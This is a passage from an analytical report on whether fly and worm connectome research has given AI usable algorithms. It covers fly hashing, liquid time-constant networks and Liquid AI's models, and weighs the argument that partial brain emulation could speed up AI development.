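The standard way to build such a code is to multiply each of the item's numbers by a random weight, add up the results, and repeat this a few times with new weights. Each repetition is called a projection, and the code is the short list of totals. The fly's method also uses random projections, but each one adds up a few of the inputs without weighting them. It computes many more totals than there are inputs and keeps only the largest, whereas the standard method computes fewer totals than inputs.

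An example with invented numbers shows how the fly's method works. Suppose a fly has five glomeruli, A to E, and six Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from two glomeruli, and only the two most active cells keep firing. The numbers in brackets are the signals from A to E for each smell.

| Kenyon cell | Apple (8, 5, 1, 3, 1) | Pear (7, 6, 2, 2, 1) | Smoke (1, 2, 7, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
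| 1: A + B | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| 2: A + D | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| 3: B + E | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 4: C + D | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5: C + E | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 6: B + D | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Tag | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 |

Apple and pear get the same tag even though all but one of their signals differ, and smoke gets a completely different tag. A fly that had learned to approach apples would also approach pears.

### What the benchmarks measured

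Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two methods on three sets of 10,000 items, two of images (SIFT and MNIST) and one of words (GloVe). For each of 1,000 queries, they found the 200 most similar items and scored how well each method's list of 200 matched them. They varied the hash length, which is the number of totals in the standard code or the number of active cells in the fly's tag.

On SIFT with a hash length of four, tags made of four randomly chosen cells scored 17.7%, about what the standard method would score. Tags made of the four most active cells scored 32.4% with the same amount of arithmetic in the projections, so most of the benefit in that test came from the competition between cells. In the best-known result, a larger fly network scored 44.8% on MNIST, compared with 16.0% for the standard method.

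That comparison was uneven because the fly's method used far more computation. *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* (Senge, 2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed that the fly's method did about three times as well as the standard method on MNIST at this hash length. But each MNIST image has 784 numbers, and the fly method's larger network has ten cells for every number, each adding up about a tenth of the inputs. That takes roughly 615,000 additions per image, 98 times the standard method's roughly 6,300 operations.

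Senge also let the standard method do as much arithmetic as the larger fly network, so it could compute hundreds of totals instead of four. It then gave better results on all four datasets (the original three and a set of odour mixtures). The fly's advantage also depended on short hashes. On words and odours, the standard method caught up at a hash length of about 8 to 16, even without extra arithmetic.

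The results are closer if the standard method stores only the sign of each total, which takes one bit. On odours, a fly tag of 92 active cells scored 0.406, where 1 is perfect. One-bit codes scored 0.454 when they used the same storage as the fly tag and 0.305 when they used the same number of operations.

The fly's method is more efficient per active cell, but not per calculation. That is little advantage on an ordinary computer, but it could matter on a brain-inspired chip like Loihi 2. Senge did not test this on hardware.

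### Checking the random wiring against connectomes

Dasgupta and colleagues based the random connections on a 2013 study in which Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs to Kenyon cells. Caron's group reported that some glomeruli supply more inputs than others, but that each Kenyon cell's combination of inputs was effectively random. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues found more structure in an electron-microscope map, particularly in the inputs from glomeruli that respond to food smells. In their simulations, the real wiring was worse than random wiring for distinguishing odours.

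Senge tested whether this matters for hashing by replacing the random connections with real ones from four connectomes. These covered seven mushroom bodies, since one includes only one side of the brain. The numbers in the 2017 account were about right. Each mushroom body had between 1,761 and 2,406 Kenyon cells with smell inputs, and each cell had five or six inputs on average.

The connections were uneven, however. The best-connected glomerulus reached about 17 times as many Kenyon cells as the least connected. In the male fly, one glomerulus reached 473 Kenyon cells on the right side, where the average was about 195. The same glomeruli tended to reach the most Kenyon cells in all four animals, so the unevenness is probably not an accident of one fly's development, although shared errors in the mapping methods could explain part of it.

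The real wiring did not improve the search. Senge compared it with degree-preserving controls, which differ from it only in which glomeruli connect to which Kenyon cells. Across 168 combinations of mushroom body, dataset and hash length, the real wiring scored a median of 1.6% lower, and it scored lower in 134 of them. This small difference disappeared on odours when Senge filled in missing measurements with estimates instead of zeros.

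Changing the spread of connections made a bigger difference. When every glomerulus reached the same number of Kenyon cells, scores rose by about 4 to 6% on average. The random wiring assumed in 2017 was already close to even, so copying the fly's own wiring from a perfect connectome would have made the search method slightly worse. The fly may benefit from the unevenness, for example because food smells matter more to it than other smells, but Senge did not test that.

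### What became of fly hashing

Researchers soon adapted the method to other problems. In 2018, Dasgupta, Stevens, Navlakha and Timothy Sheehan proposed that the same circuit detects novelty. Each time the fly smells something, the output synapses of the Kenyon cells in that smell's tag weaken, so a familiar smell produces a weaker signal than a new one. Computer scientists use a similar data structure, the Bloom filter, to record which items a program has already processed.

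Senge tested a graded version of this filter. If a Kenyon cell has fired for c of the n stored items, its output weight is:

w = 1 − c / n

A new item's novelty is the average weight of the cells in its tag. For example, a cell that fired for 30 of 100 stored items has a weight of 0.7. The filter scored about 0.74 at spotting unfamiliar digits and only 0.56 at spotting unfamiliar odour mixtures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier with one such filter for each digit was right about 70% of the time. Using the fly's real wiring did not improve any of these results.

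Later versions keep the large, sparse layer but change other parts of the method. *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing* (2018) added ways of grouping similar tags so that a search has fewer of them to check. Two other versions replaced the 2017 method's random connections with learned ones. *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (2020) introduced BioHash, which learns its connections from the data with a rule modelled on how synapses change. In 2021, Liang, Ryali and colleagues used a learned version to produce word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words.

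Yang Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha have also used the circuit for continual learning, in which a network has to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Sparse tags should help because learning something new changes the synapses of only a few cells, which leaves most earlier learning intact.

Academic researchers still use fly hashing. *Bioinspired random projections for robust, sparse classification* (2022) applied it to classification, and *Approximate Vector Set Search Inspired by Fly Olfactory Neural System* (2024) applied it to searches in which each item is a set of lists of numbers. *On Design Choices in Similarity-Preserving Sparse Randomized Embeddings* (Kleyko and Rachkovskij, 2025) found that performance varies drastically with choices such as how the user prepares the data and forms the random connections. Nine years after the method was published, there is little sign that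 commercial search engines or AI developers have adopted it.

### From a worm's reflex to a steering network

Tapping a worm's dish usually makes the worm back away, though it sometimes moves forward. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) describes the circuit behind this tap-withdrawal reflex. Touch-sensing neurons at the front and back of the body send signals to two classes of interneuron, PVC and AVD. These pass the signals to the command neurons AVA, which drive backward movement, and AVB, which drive forward movement. Catharine Rankin and colleagues described the reflex in 1990. In 1996, Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin simulated the circuit to predict what its synapses do.

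In *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017) used the worm's reflex circuit for choosing between forwards and backwards movement to balance a pole on a moving cart. They kept the circuit's wiring and trained the properties of its neurons and synapses by trial and error, changing these properties at random and keeping a change if the pole stayed up for longer.

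Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, extended this to other tasks, including parking a real wheeled robot after training in simulation. Their version of the circuit has 11 neurons and 28 synapses. They compared it with randomly wired circuits of the same size and with two standard networks with the same number of cells: a perceptron and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences. The scores are average rewards, so higher is better.

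| Controller | Balancing a pole | Driving up a steep hill | Making a simulated cheetah run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit | 1,168 | 91.5 | 2,587 |
| Random circuits | 138 | 54.0 | 1,743 |
| Perceptron | 1,177 | 95.9 | 1,272 |
| LSTM | 629 | 97.5 | 1,589 |

The worm's circuit did better than random circuits on all three tasks. But the results varied a lot between runs, and in another comparison in the same paper it scored only 866 for balancing the pole. The random circuits were also a fairly weak control. They had the same numbers of neurons and synapses as the worm's circuit and no synapses onto sensory neurons, but the program otherwise joined neurons at random. With so few synapses, some of these circuits may have had no good route from the sensors to the motors. The perceptron and LSTM were much smaller than the ones engineers normally use, so beating them on the cheetah task is little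 evidence of how the worm's circuit compares with the best available controllers.

The best-known result came two years later, when Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, built a network that kept a car in its lane. A conventional convolutional network reduced the camera image to 32 numbers, and 19 neurons joined by 253 synapses turned those numbers into a steering command. The group designed the 19 neurons as a new sparse network instead of copying the tap-withdrawal circuit. The network followed the worm's general layout, where signals pass from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons.

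According to the journalist Yuan (2020), the system's lane-keeping errors were comparable to those of a convolutional network, an LSTM and another recurrent network. The whole system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and its steering part had 970 times fewer connections than the LSTM. The LSTM did best in a passive test on recorded driving, but it failed to drive properly when the researchers added disturbances to the input, which the worm-inspired network handled better.

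Hasani told ISTA, the Austrian institute where Lechner worked, that the main advantages were robustness and being able to see what each neuron was doing. A person can inspect all 19 neurons, but the convolutional network that interprets the road is as hard to inspect as any other. The comparison can't show whether the layout taken from the worm helped, because the other networks differed in both neuron type and wiring. A fairer control would use the same neurons with random connections.

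### A time constant that depends on the input

The neurons in the steering network are unusual in how they respond to time. A leaky neuron covers about 63% of the distance to a new level in one time constant. In an ordinary continuous-time network, each neuron's time constant stays the same once training is over. If x is the neuron's state, τ its time constant and f the input from other neurons and the outside world, then:

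dx/dt = −x/τ + f

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, multiplied the input by the distance between the neuron's present state and a fixed level, A:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f × (A − x)

Collecting the terms that contain x gives the liquid equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A

The input now appears in two places. It pulls the neuron towards A, and it also changes how fast the neuron gets there. The effective time constant is:

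τ / (1 + τ × f)

Suppose τ is one second. With no input, the neuron takes about a second to respond to a change. If f rises to 4 per second, the time constant falls to 0.2 seconds and the neuron moves toward 80% of A. When the input stops, the neuron slows down again. It can therefore react quickly to a sudden event and hold its state when little is happening. Hasani and colleagues also proved that the neuron's state stays within fixed limits however large the input becomes, which is useful in a machine that must stay under control.

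Real neurons work in a similar way. An open synapse lets current flow through the cell's membrane, which pushes the voltage towards a particular level and makes it change faster. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trace the liquid behaviour to the worm's synapses in *Designing worm-inspired neural networks for interpretable robotic control* (2019), but the same equation describes synapses in many animals.

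Hasani and colleagues compared liquid networks with an LSTM and three kinds of continuous-time network on seven tasks. The figures for traffic and power use are errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Liquid network | LSTM | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | 69.6% | 64.6% | 68.3% |
| Whether a room is occupied | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| What a person is doing | 95.7% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
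| Handwritten digits, as a sequence | 97.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Traffic | 0.099 | 0.169 | 0.224 |
| Power use | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.586 |
| Ozone levels | 0.302 | 0.284 | 0.260 |

The liquid network came first in four of the seven tests. Only its lead on traffic is convincing, because its lead in the other three was smaller than the runner-up's usual variation between runs. Liquid networks also had the lowest error in a separate test of predicting a simulated cheetah's movement (2.31, against 2.50 for the LSTM).

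Engineers already had something like an input-dependent time constant. The gates in an LSTM use the input to set how much of its memory it keeps, and therefore how fast old information fades. One of the three competing models in the table, the continuous-time gated recurrent unit, dates from 2017 and also adjusts its time scales to the input. The liquid equation is a neat, stable way to get this effect with few neurons.

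The inventors of liquid networks acknowledged that the networks had trouble learning connections between events far apart in time. The networks also needed more time and memory than simpler ones because a solver had to work through the equation in small steps. In 2022, Hasani and others found a formula that approximates the solution in one step. They called the networks that use it closed-form continuous-time networks, or CfC. According to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), CfC matches the accuracy of the original with much less computation. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that CfC needs about as much computation as an LSTM.

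Academic researchers still use the idea. For example, *Liquid Fusion of Heterogeneous Representations Towards General Salient Object Detection* (2026) uses a version of the liquid equation to combine two descriptions of an image and find the object that stands out most.

### What Liquid AI's models use now

Hasani and Lechner founded Liquid AI with two co-authors, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus. The company, which VentureBeat describes as an offshoot of MIT, sells language models small enough to run on phones and laptops. If those models used liquid neurons, a commercial AI product would be using a principle inspired by the worm.

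Liquid AI's second generation of models doesn't appear to use liquid designs. The company's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains how it chose their design. An automated search combined many kinds of building blocks into candidate models, trained them, and measured their quality, speed and memory use on a phone and a laptop. The options included CfC and another liquid design called Liquid-S4, but the search repeatedly selected a mixture of two non-liquid blocks. In the three smallest models, 10 of the 16 layers are gated short convolutions, and the other six use attention, the mechanism behind transformers.

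A gated short convolution works on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. For each token, it computes three lists of numbers, B, C and h, and combines them as follows:

y = B × h

z = a weighted sum of y over three neighbouring tokens

output = a weighted sum of the values in C × z

The gates, B and C, depend on the input, so they can strengthen a signal or switch it off. The input also controls how liquid neurons process information, which may be why *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* calls LFM2 "liquid-inspired". But LFM2's gated layers have no time constant and no state that changes according to a differential equation. The technical report relates them to components of other recent language models and doesn't mention the worm.

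Newer models have kept to this design. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), released on 13 October, adds a larger vocabulary, a longer context window and more training to an earlier model. Two weeks later, Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) described a new generation with 24 layers: 13 gated short convolutions, five layers of attention to nearby text and six of attention to the whole text. The company does not list any liquid layers. It again used an automated search, this time on 14 combinations of hardware and software.

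This is good evidence that liquid neurons are not the best choice for a small language model, because Liquid AI's founders had strong reason to favor their own invention and still dropped it when other designs did better. The search tested only language tasks on consumer devices, so it doesn't show how liquid networks compare at the jobs they were designed for, such as steering a vehicle or following a sensor. Liquid AI also has not published separate scores for CfC, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to being chosen.

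### Where the ideas came from

| Idea | Source |
|---|---|
| A few random inputs to each Kenyon cell | Tracing of fly neurons, 2013 |
| Only about 5% of Kenyon cells firing | Recordings from living flies, 2008 to 2014 |
| Hashing that keeps similar items together | Computer science, 1990s |
| The tap-withdrawal circuit | The worm's wiring diagram and experiments on touch, 1980s and 1990 |
| Equations for the circuit's synapses | General models of neurons and the 1996 simulation of the reflex |
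| A time constant that varies with the input | The same general models |

Fly hashing was developed without a connectome or a simulation of the fly's brain. The full wiring of an adult mushroom body became available only in 2020, three years after the algorithm. The fly contributed a particular combination of steps. *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing* points out that computer scientists had already tried sparse projections and competition between values, but in separate hashing methods. Dasgupta and colleagues also had to know about locality-sensitive hashing to recognise it in a fly.

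The line of algorithms based on the worm does begin with a connectome. The first controllers copied the wiring of a real circuit, and their equations drew on a simulation of that circuit. The researchers also worked on simulating the worm's whole nervous system. In 2017, Hasani, Grosu and others published a simulator of the worm's brain, and in 2018 Hasani and Grosu co-wrote the paper on c302, OpenWorm's program for generating worm nervous systems. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018), one of the first papers on liquid networks, cites the c302 paper.

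But each stage used less of the worm's biology. The 2020 steering network replaced the worm's connections with a designed layout, and the liquid equation works with any wiring. Hasani and colleagues describe the equation as only "loosely" related to models of neurons in small animals, and they cite textbook descriptions of the nerve cell, one of which dates back to work from 1907.

### Whether this counts as spillover

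The worm is the strongest case for calling these methods spillover. A group that was simulating a nervous system turned part of the simulation into a robot controller, drew a more general method from it and later started an AI company. It did this with 11 neurons, while the full simulation of the worm was unfinished, as it still is. This is close to the worry that partial results could reach AI long before any emulation runs.

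Fly hashing supports a more indirect version of the argument, because it shows that a fairly rough description of one circuit can be enough for someone with the right training to devise a new algorithm. Charles Stevens told the Salk Institute (2017) that the work was "a proof of principle" for improving computers with methods from the brain. Connectomes describe thousands of circuits in far more detail than Stevens and his colleagues had, so they could make such discoveries more common.

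The argument against crediting emulation research, meaning work that aims to copy a brain, is that it produced neither fly hashing nor liquid networks. The biologists who described the fly's smell circuit and the worm's reflex wanted to understand smell, touch and learning. The National Science Foundation and the US Army paid for fly hashing. A European electronics programme and the aircraft maker Boeing partly funded liquid networks, which suggests that the sponsors wanted better machines. Fly hashing would almost certainly exist without emulation research. The liquid equation probably would too, since the physics behind it was in textbooks, although its inventors might not have thought of it without their work on the worm.

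The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define spillover. If it includes anything AI gains from studying neural circuits, fly hashing and the worm controllers both count, but limits on emulation projects would have done little to prevent either. If the knowledge has to come from research aimed at emulation, fly hashing doesn't count. The worm controllers are a borderline case because of their connection to c302, and AI gained mostly experience with simulating neurons from them.

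Four years passed between the tracing of Kenyon cell inputs and the hashing algorithm, and 31 between the worm's wiring diagram and the first controller based on it. The map of the adult fly's brain is only two years old, so it may be too early to expect similar results from it.

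## What the small-animal evidence says about larger brain emulation

Some people worry that researchers working toward emulating a mouse or human brain will learn things that speed up AI, since those brains have many more abilities that AI developers would like to copy. Few expect a simulated fly to speed up AI by itself. Results from flies and worms are relevant to this worry only to the extent that larger brains are likely to follow the same pattern.

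### The partial-emulation argument

Some people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe think that research aimed at human brain emulation does more harm than good unless it gets nearly all the way. They have no objection to the goal. A faithful emulation would be a person with human values, and a person who could think faster than everyone else and improve their own mind might be able to protect humanity from dangerous AI. Their objection is to what would come first:

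1. Researchers will learn to copy some parts of the brain long before others, because the parts differ greatly in how hard they are to measure and model.
2. If a finished emulation would be as capable as a person, some of the partial emulations that precede it must contain part of what makes people capable.
3. AI developers can use such a part without the rest, by training an ordinary network to fill the gaps.
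4. The knowledge will reach AI developers, because a project this long and large cannot keep its methods secret.
5. AI that becomes more capable without becoming more human makes a catastrophe more likely.

On this view, solving anywhere between about 5% and 95% of the brain emulation problem would leave the world worse off, and a project that makes real progress is most likely to end up in that range. A partial emulation could be dangerous without thinking or behaving like an animal. Even an accurate model of how one human neuron changes over several weeks might be dangerous.

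Research on the fly and the worm strongly supports the claim that progress in brain emulation is piecemeal. Fly models predict responses to taste well but responses to smell badly, and the best worm simulation crawls towards food but cannot learn. Knowledge about these animals also spreads fast. The map of the male fly's 125 million connections took a decade of collaboration, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*. Developers were using it to play Doom within days of its release, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). A private company could guard its data better, but its staff would still know which methods had worked.

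Researchers already routinely use training to fill gaps. Lappalainen and colleagues did this with the fly's visual system, and Jin and colleagues did it with the whole brain. Their work shows that developers can combine copied wiring with training, but not that they gain anything from it, because neither group showed that its network outperforms an ordinary one given the same amount of computation.

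The weakest step in the argument is the claim that some parts of a capable brain must be useful separately, because an ability can depend on many parts working together. For example, an emulation might need a very detailed model of each neuron to reproduce a particular person, but an AI developer who borrowed that model would get only a slower version of today's artificial neurons.

Copying a brain without understanding it would not necessarily avoid the danger. 80,000 Hours suggests that if emulation works by scanning and simulating brains, the main limits will be on scanning and simulation, not on knowledge. Anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of its cortex, the outer layer that people rely on for language and planning, and could then enlarge and train that piece without understanding it.

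### What would count against the argument

People who accept the argument can grant that AI has gained little from fly and worm models, and reply that emulation has not come far enough to produce anything useful. That reply is reasonable, but if they give it for every partial emulation that yields nothing useful, then nothing could count against the argument until somebody finished emulating a human. They would need to say in advance how much progress ought to produce something useful.

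Some results that should lower their confidence are:

- Researchers publish a fly or mouse model that learns as the animal does, and AI developers who try its learning rule find that it does no better than existing methods.
- A well-funded laboratory works out how a piece of mammalian cortex learns, and the method turns out to be one that engineers already had.
- An emulation becomes useful only when almost all its parts are in place.

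The opposite results would support the argument, especially if a developer adopted a rule from a partial emulation and showed that it improved a product. Nobody has run any of these tests, mostly because no model of a whole nervous system learns as its animal does.

### An estimate measured in days

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the danger of spillover into AI as negligible. It still considers emulation research a poor investment, because emulations will probably arrive too late to make AI safer. To estimate how much a $100 million emulation project would speed up AI, one appendix multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the project's share of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience.

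| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Project's share of relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Product × 365 days | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The essay labels the last row as acceleration per year of the time remaining until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. That label doesn't fit the reasoning behind it. Suppose that AGI is T years away and that relevant neuroscience costs S dollars a year. The project then makes up $100 million ÷ (S × T) of all the spending until AGI, so:

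acceleration in years = neuroscience's share × T × $100 million ÷ (S × T)

T cancels out, as the author notes, so one project of this size would bring AGI forward by 0.2 to 4 days in total, however far away AGI is. The yearly figure would apply only to a project that spent $100 million every year.

The author used Anthropic's Claude extensively for the estimates and says the appendices were mostly written by Claude. The arithmetic in this estimate is easy to check, but the inputs are less certain.

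The essay's figure for neuroscience's share of AI progress comes partly from a list of 20 major innovations. The author classes two, convolutional networks and the basic idea of a neural network, as strongly influenced by neuroscience, five as weakly influenced and 13 as not influenced. The author puts the share at 20% over the whole history of AI on a generous count, about 5% over the past 15 years and close to nothing in the past five. A list like this gives the idea of a neural network the same weight as a technique for making training more stable, although most of the other entries would not exist without neural networks.

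The essay also uses spending as evidence. Companies and governments spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and $2–4 billion on the kinds of neuroscience that study how brains compute. The essay argues that if neuroscience contributed much more than 2% of AI progress, the AI industry would be missing a great opportunity by not funding more of it. But AI companies can read published neuroscience for free, so they have little reason to fund it even if they find it valuable.

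The high figure of 10% allows for a rare breakthrough. If there is a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience gives AI developers an idea that saves them five years, the average gain is one year per decade, or 10%.

The project's share of neuroscience is also uncertain, because the essay uses different totals in different places. Its table puts relevant neuroscience spending at $1–2 billion a year. Using $4 billion, the top of the range in its spending comparison, lowers the central estimate to about 0.3 days. Using $0.5 billion, its figure elsewhere for all basic neuroscience, raises the estimate to 2.2 days, so the answer is still a few days at most.

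A bigger problem is that the formula treats every dollar of neuroscience as equally useful to AI. People who fear partial emulations expect emulation research to be unusually useful, because it aims to make brain mechanisms run on a computer. If it were ten times as useful per dollar, the central estimate would be about eight days and the high one about five weeks. A small chance of a major discovery could matter more than either. For example, a 1% chance that the project brings AGI forward by five years is an expected acceleration of 18 days. The essay makes a good case that an average neuroscience project hardly affects AI, but its opponents worry about exceptional ones.

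The two sides come closest to agreeing on what would happen if governments halted AI development. According to the essay, emulations could reduce risk mainly in that case, because AI would otherwise outpace them. People who fear spillover think brain research would then be especially dangerous, because it could uncover the kind of AI methods the halt was meant to prevent. Neuroscience's share of AI progress would also grow, from 3% to about 24% if the halt cut all other progress by 90%. The essay's estimate therefore fits a halt, when emulation would be most valuable, much less well than it fits a world in which AI companies carry on as they are.

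### How well flies and worms represent larger brains

The male fly's map covers more neurons than any other so far, but a human brain has about 500,000 times as many. A fly also has no cerebral cortex, so if the methods that would most help AI are in the cortex, studying flies might never reveal them.

Most fly and worm models also leave out learning, which is probably the part of a brain that an AI developer would want most. Their synapses are fixed, with rare exceptions such as the odour-learning model by Asis, so they can show how a circuit responds but not how it learned to do so. The fly maps are also recent (FlyWire published its map in October 2024), so they may still lead to useful ideas.

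In other respects, small animals should make spillover easier. Dasgupta and colleagues described the fly's smell circuit in three steps, and the worm circuit that Hasani and colleagues turned into a controller has only 11 neurons. A method that depends on millions of neurons in the cortex could be much harder to recognise and write down. Biologists can also test an idea by switching specific neurons on or off in hundreds of flies, which they cannot do in people.

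Flies and worms probably contain fewer methods worth copying than a mammal does. Those methods should be easier to find, but the shortage probably matters more. Engineers already had good ways to do much of what these animals do, including detecting motion and learning from rewards, so a fly was unlikely to provide new ones. There is still no better test of whether connectomes can give AI usable principles, because no one has mapped a complete mammalian connectome.

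### Mapping wiring and finding learning rules

Some safety researchers who fear brain-like AI still support mapping whole brains. They think the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, especially how it works out things the animal has never encountered. A connectome records the results of learning at one moment, not the learning procedure. Language models are already very good at using existing knowledge, so a frozen copy of what one person knew would add little.

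These researchers also think that AI developers can already learn about the cortex from decades of small studies. In their view, a whole-brain map would be most useful for understanding deeper regions, where thousands of distinct groups of neurons produce drives such as hunger and the desire for company. Knowing how those drives work might help people build AI that cares about others, but it would do much less to make AI more capable.

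Their opponents reply that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex and would be useful to anyone building a partial emulation. A full emulation also needs more than the map. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To keep doing so for longer, it would need rules for how synapses change over hours and how connections grow and disappear over days or weeks.

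Finding those rules would be expensive. The essay describes growing neurons in a laboratory, stimulating them, and then destroying them to read their chemical state. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need. The field might have to pay for this work only once, because people's brains probably differ much more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

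Learning rules pose a greater risk of spillover into AI than wiring does, because a general rule for changing synapses might work in a network that doesn't resemble any brain, while one person's wiring is mostly useful for emulating that person.

The small-animal evidence fits the view that wiring is safer than learning rules. Using a fly's wiring in artificial networks has not yet produced anything clearly better than engineers' own designs. Even the learning rule in Asis's model came from experiments, not from the wiring map. But this evidence can't show how dangerous learning rules would be, because models of the fly and worm have not supplied a new one.

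### How far the evidence should change someone's mind

Consider the claim that partial emulations readily give AI developers useful principles. One person starts out 80% confident in it and another 20% confident. Both then learn that the fly and worm models have led to no clear case of spillover. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

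Suppose the chance of seeing no spillover by now is 95% if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the chance depends on how well flies and worms represent larger brains. Someone who thinks these animals are too small and their models too incomplete to produce much might put it at 60%. The first person's odds would then fall from 4 to about 2.5 (4 × 0.60 ÷ 0.95), or 72% confidence. All these numbers are illustrative.

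| Chance of no spillover yet if the claim is true | Confidence of someone who started at 80% | Confidence of someone who started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (flies and worms are no guide) | 80% | 20% |
| 60% (a weak guide) | 72% | 14% |
| 20% (a good guide) | 46% | 5% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable. The top row favors the claim too much, because researchers have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and have often tried to use fly and worm wiring in AI. The bottom row counts too heavily against the claim, because the models do not learn and the fly maps are very new. Under the middle row, two people who strongly disagreed at the start would still strongly disagree.

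The result also depends on what counts as spillover. Someone who counts the worm-inspired controllers as a minor case of spillover might think such a case had a 50% chance of appearing by now if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Their confidence in the claim would then rise from 80% to 87%, or from 20% to 29%.

A mouse model that learned like a mouse would be a far better test. Suppose it gave AI developers nothing, and that this outcome had a 10% chance if the claim were true and a 90% chance if it were false. The person who gave the claim a 72% probability would then lower it to about 22%.

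### Projects aimed at larger brains

Flourish, a company founded in 2025, is looking for brain algorithms to use in AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $2.5 billion and that Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. Its founders, neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and former Amazon executive Rob Williams, plan to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may play a key part in how the cortex processes information. If the cortex repeats one basic circuit many times, as the fly's optic lobe does, a good model of one column could explain a great deal about the cortex.

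Flourish aims to reduce AI's power use by more than a factor of ten and expects a breakthrough within five years. It also plans to offer a model that learns continuously on consumer devices. The investment shows that some wealthy investors think the brain contains methods AI still lacks, but it is not evidence that they are right.

Flourish's research is aimed at AI from the start, so its discoveries would not be spillover in the strict sense. The company still matters to the partial-emulation argument because it has the staff, money and motive to use whatever emulation projects publish, which makes uptake more likely. It would also continue its research if every emulation project stopped, so restricting those projects would achieve less.

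The $100 million estimate also looks less reassuring when applied to Flourish. On the table's assumptions, Flourish's $500 million is 25–50% of a year's relevant neuroscience, so the central formula gives an acceleration of about three to five days. That forecast would be odd because the company will probably either find nothing important or find something that produces an acceleration of much more than five days.

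Eon Systems hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes a much slower forecast from Schons, who expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, if researchers first succeed with a smaller brain. Schons adds that it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer.

The essay's figures suggest that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about four years. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, could be much faster, but nobody has yet achieved the resolution required for a connectome with the fastest microscopes. Tracing the neurons would be harder still, because proofreading 70 million of them at 40 hours each would take 2.8 billion hours, so software would have to do nearly all of it.

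If Eon fell short, it might leave behind a model of mouse cortex with fixed synapses and many gaps. The partial-emulation argument is about unfinished products like this, which AI developers could try to train for other purposes.

A Stanford project aims to model the human brain but relies less on copying. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the project will train a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The article also reports doubts about whether the model is feasible or would be useful. If the model only matches recordings, it will be a simulation, not an emulation, and will reveal little about whether partial emulations help AI.

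### Whether faster AI makes brain principles easier to find or less useful

AI could make it much easier to extract methods from brain data. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, but the essay predicts that AI will remove the need for this manual work. AI could also find methods in circuits that people would miss. Seung's predictions about fly vision and the discovery of fly hashing both depended on somebody recognising a familiar pattern, while an AI system could turn thousands of unfamiliar circuits into programs and test them.

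Experiments will be harder to speed up. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature, however good the software is. AI may therefore help researchers learn more from existing wiring maps well before it helps them find the rules by which brains learn, which are probably more valuable.

AI has improved very quickly with little recent help from neuroscience. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (The Transmitter, 2026), David Sussillo traces how the two fields separated and considers where they might still work together. Neuroscience is most likely to help with energy use and continuous learning, the problems Flourish has chosen, because the brain still has an advantage in both, though engineers may solve them without studying the brain.

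The essay estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. That is a good reason to doubt that emulated people could compete with AI at work. It doesn't settle whether emulation research can help AI, because a developer could borrow a single learning rule without paying to run an emulation.

Timing is a better reason to expect less spillover. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, while the essay's author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The author thinks a human emulation would take at least about another year after AGI, and would by then be of little use to AI development. If those dates are roughly right, partial emulations have only a few years to speed up AI, unless governments slow AI down while letting brain research continue.
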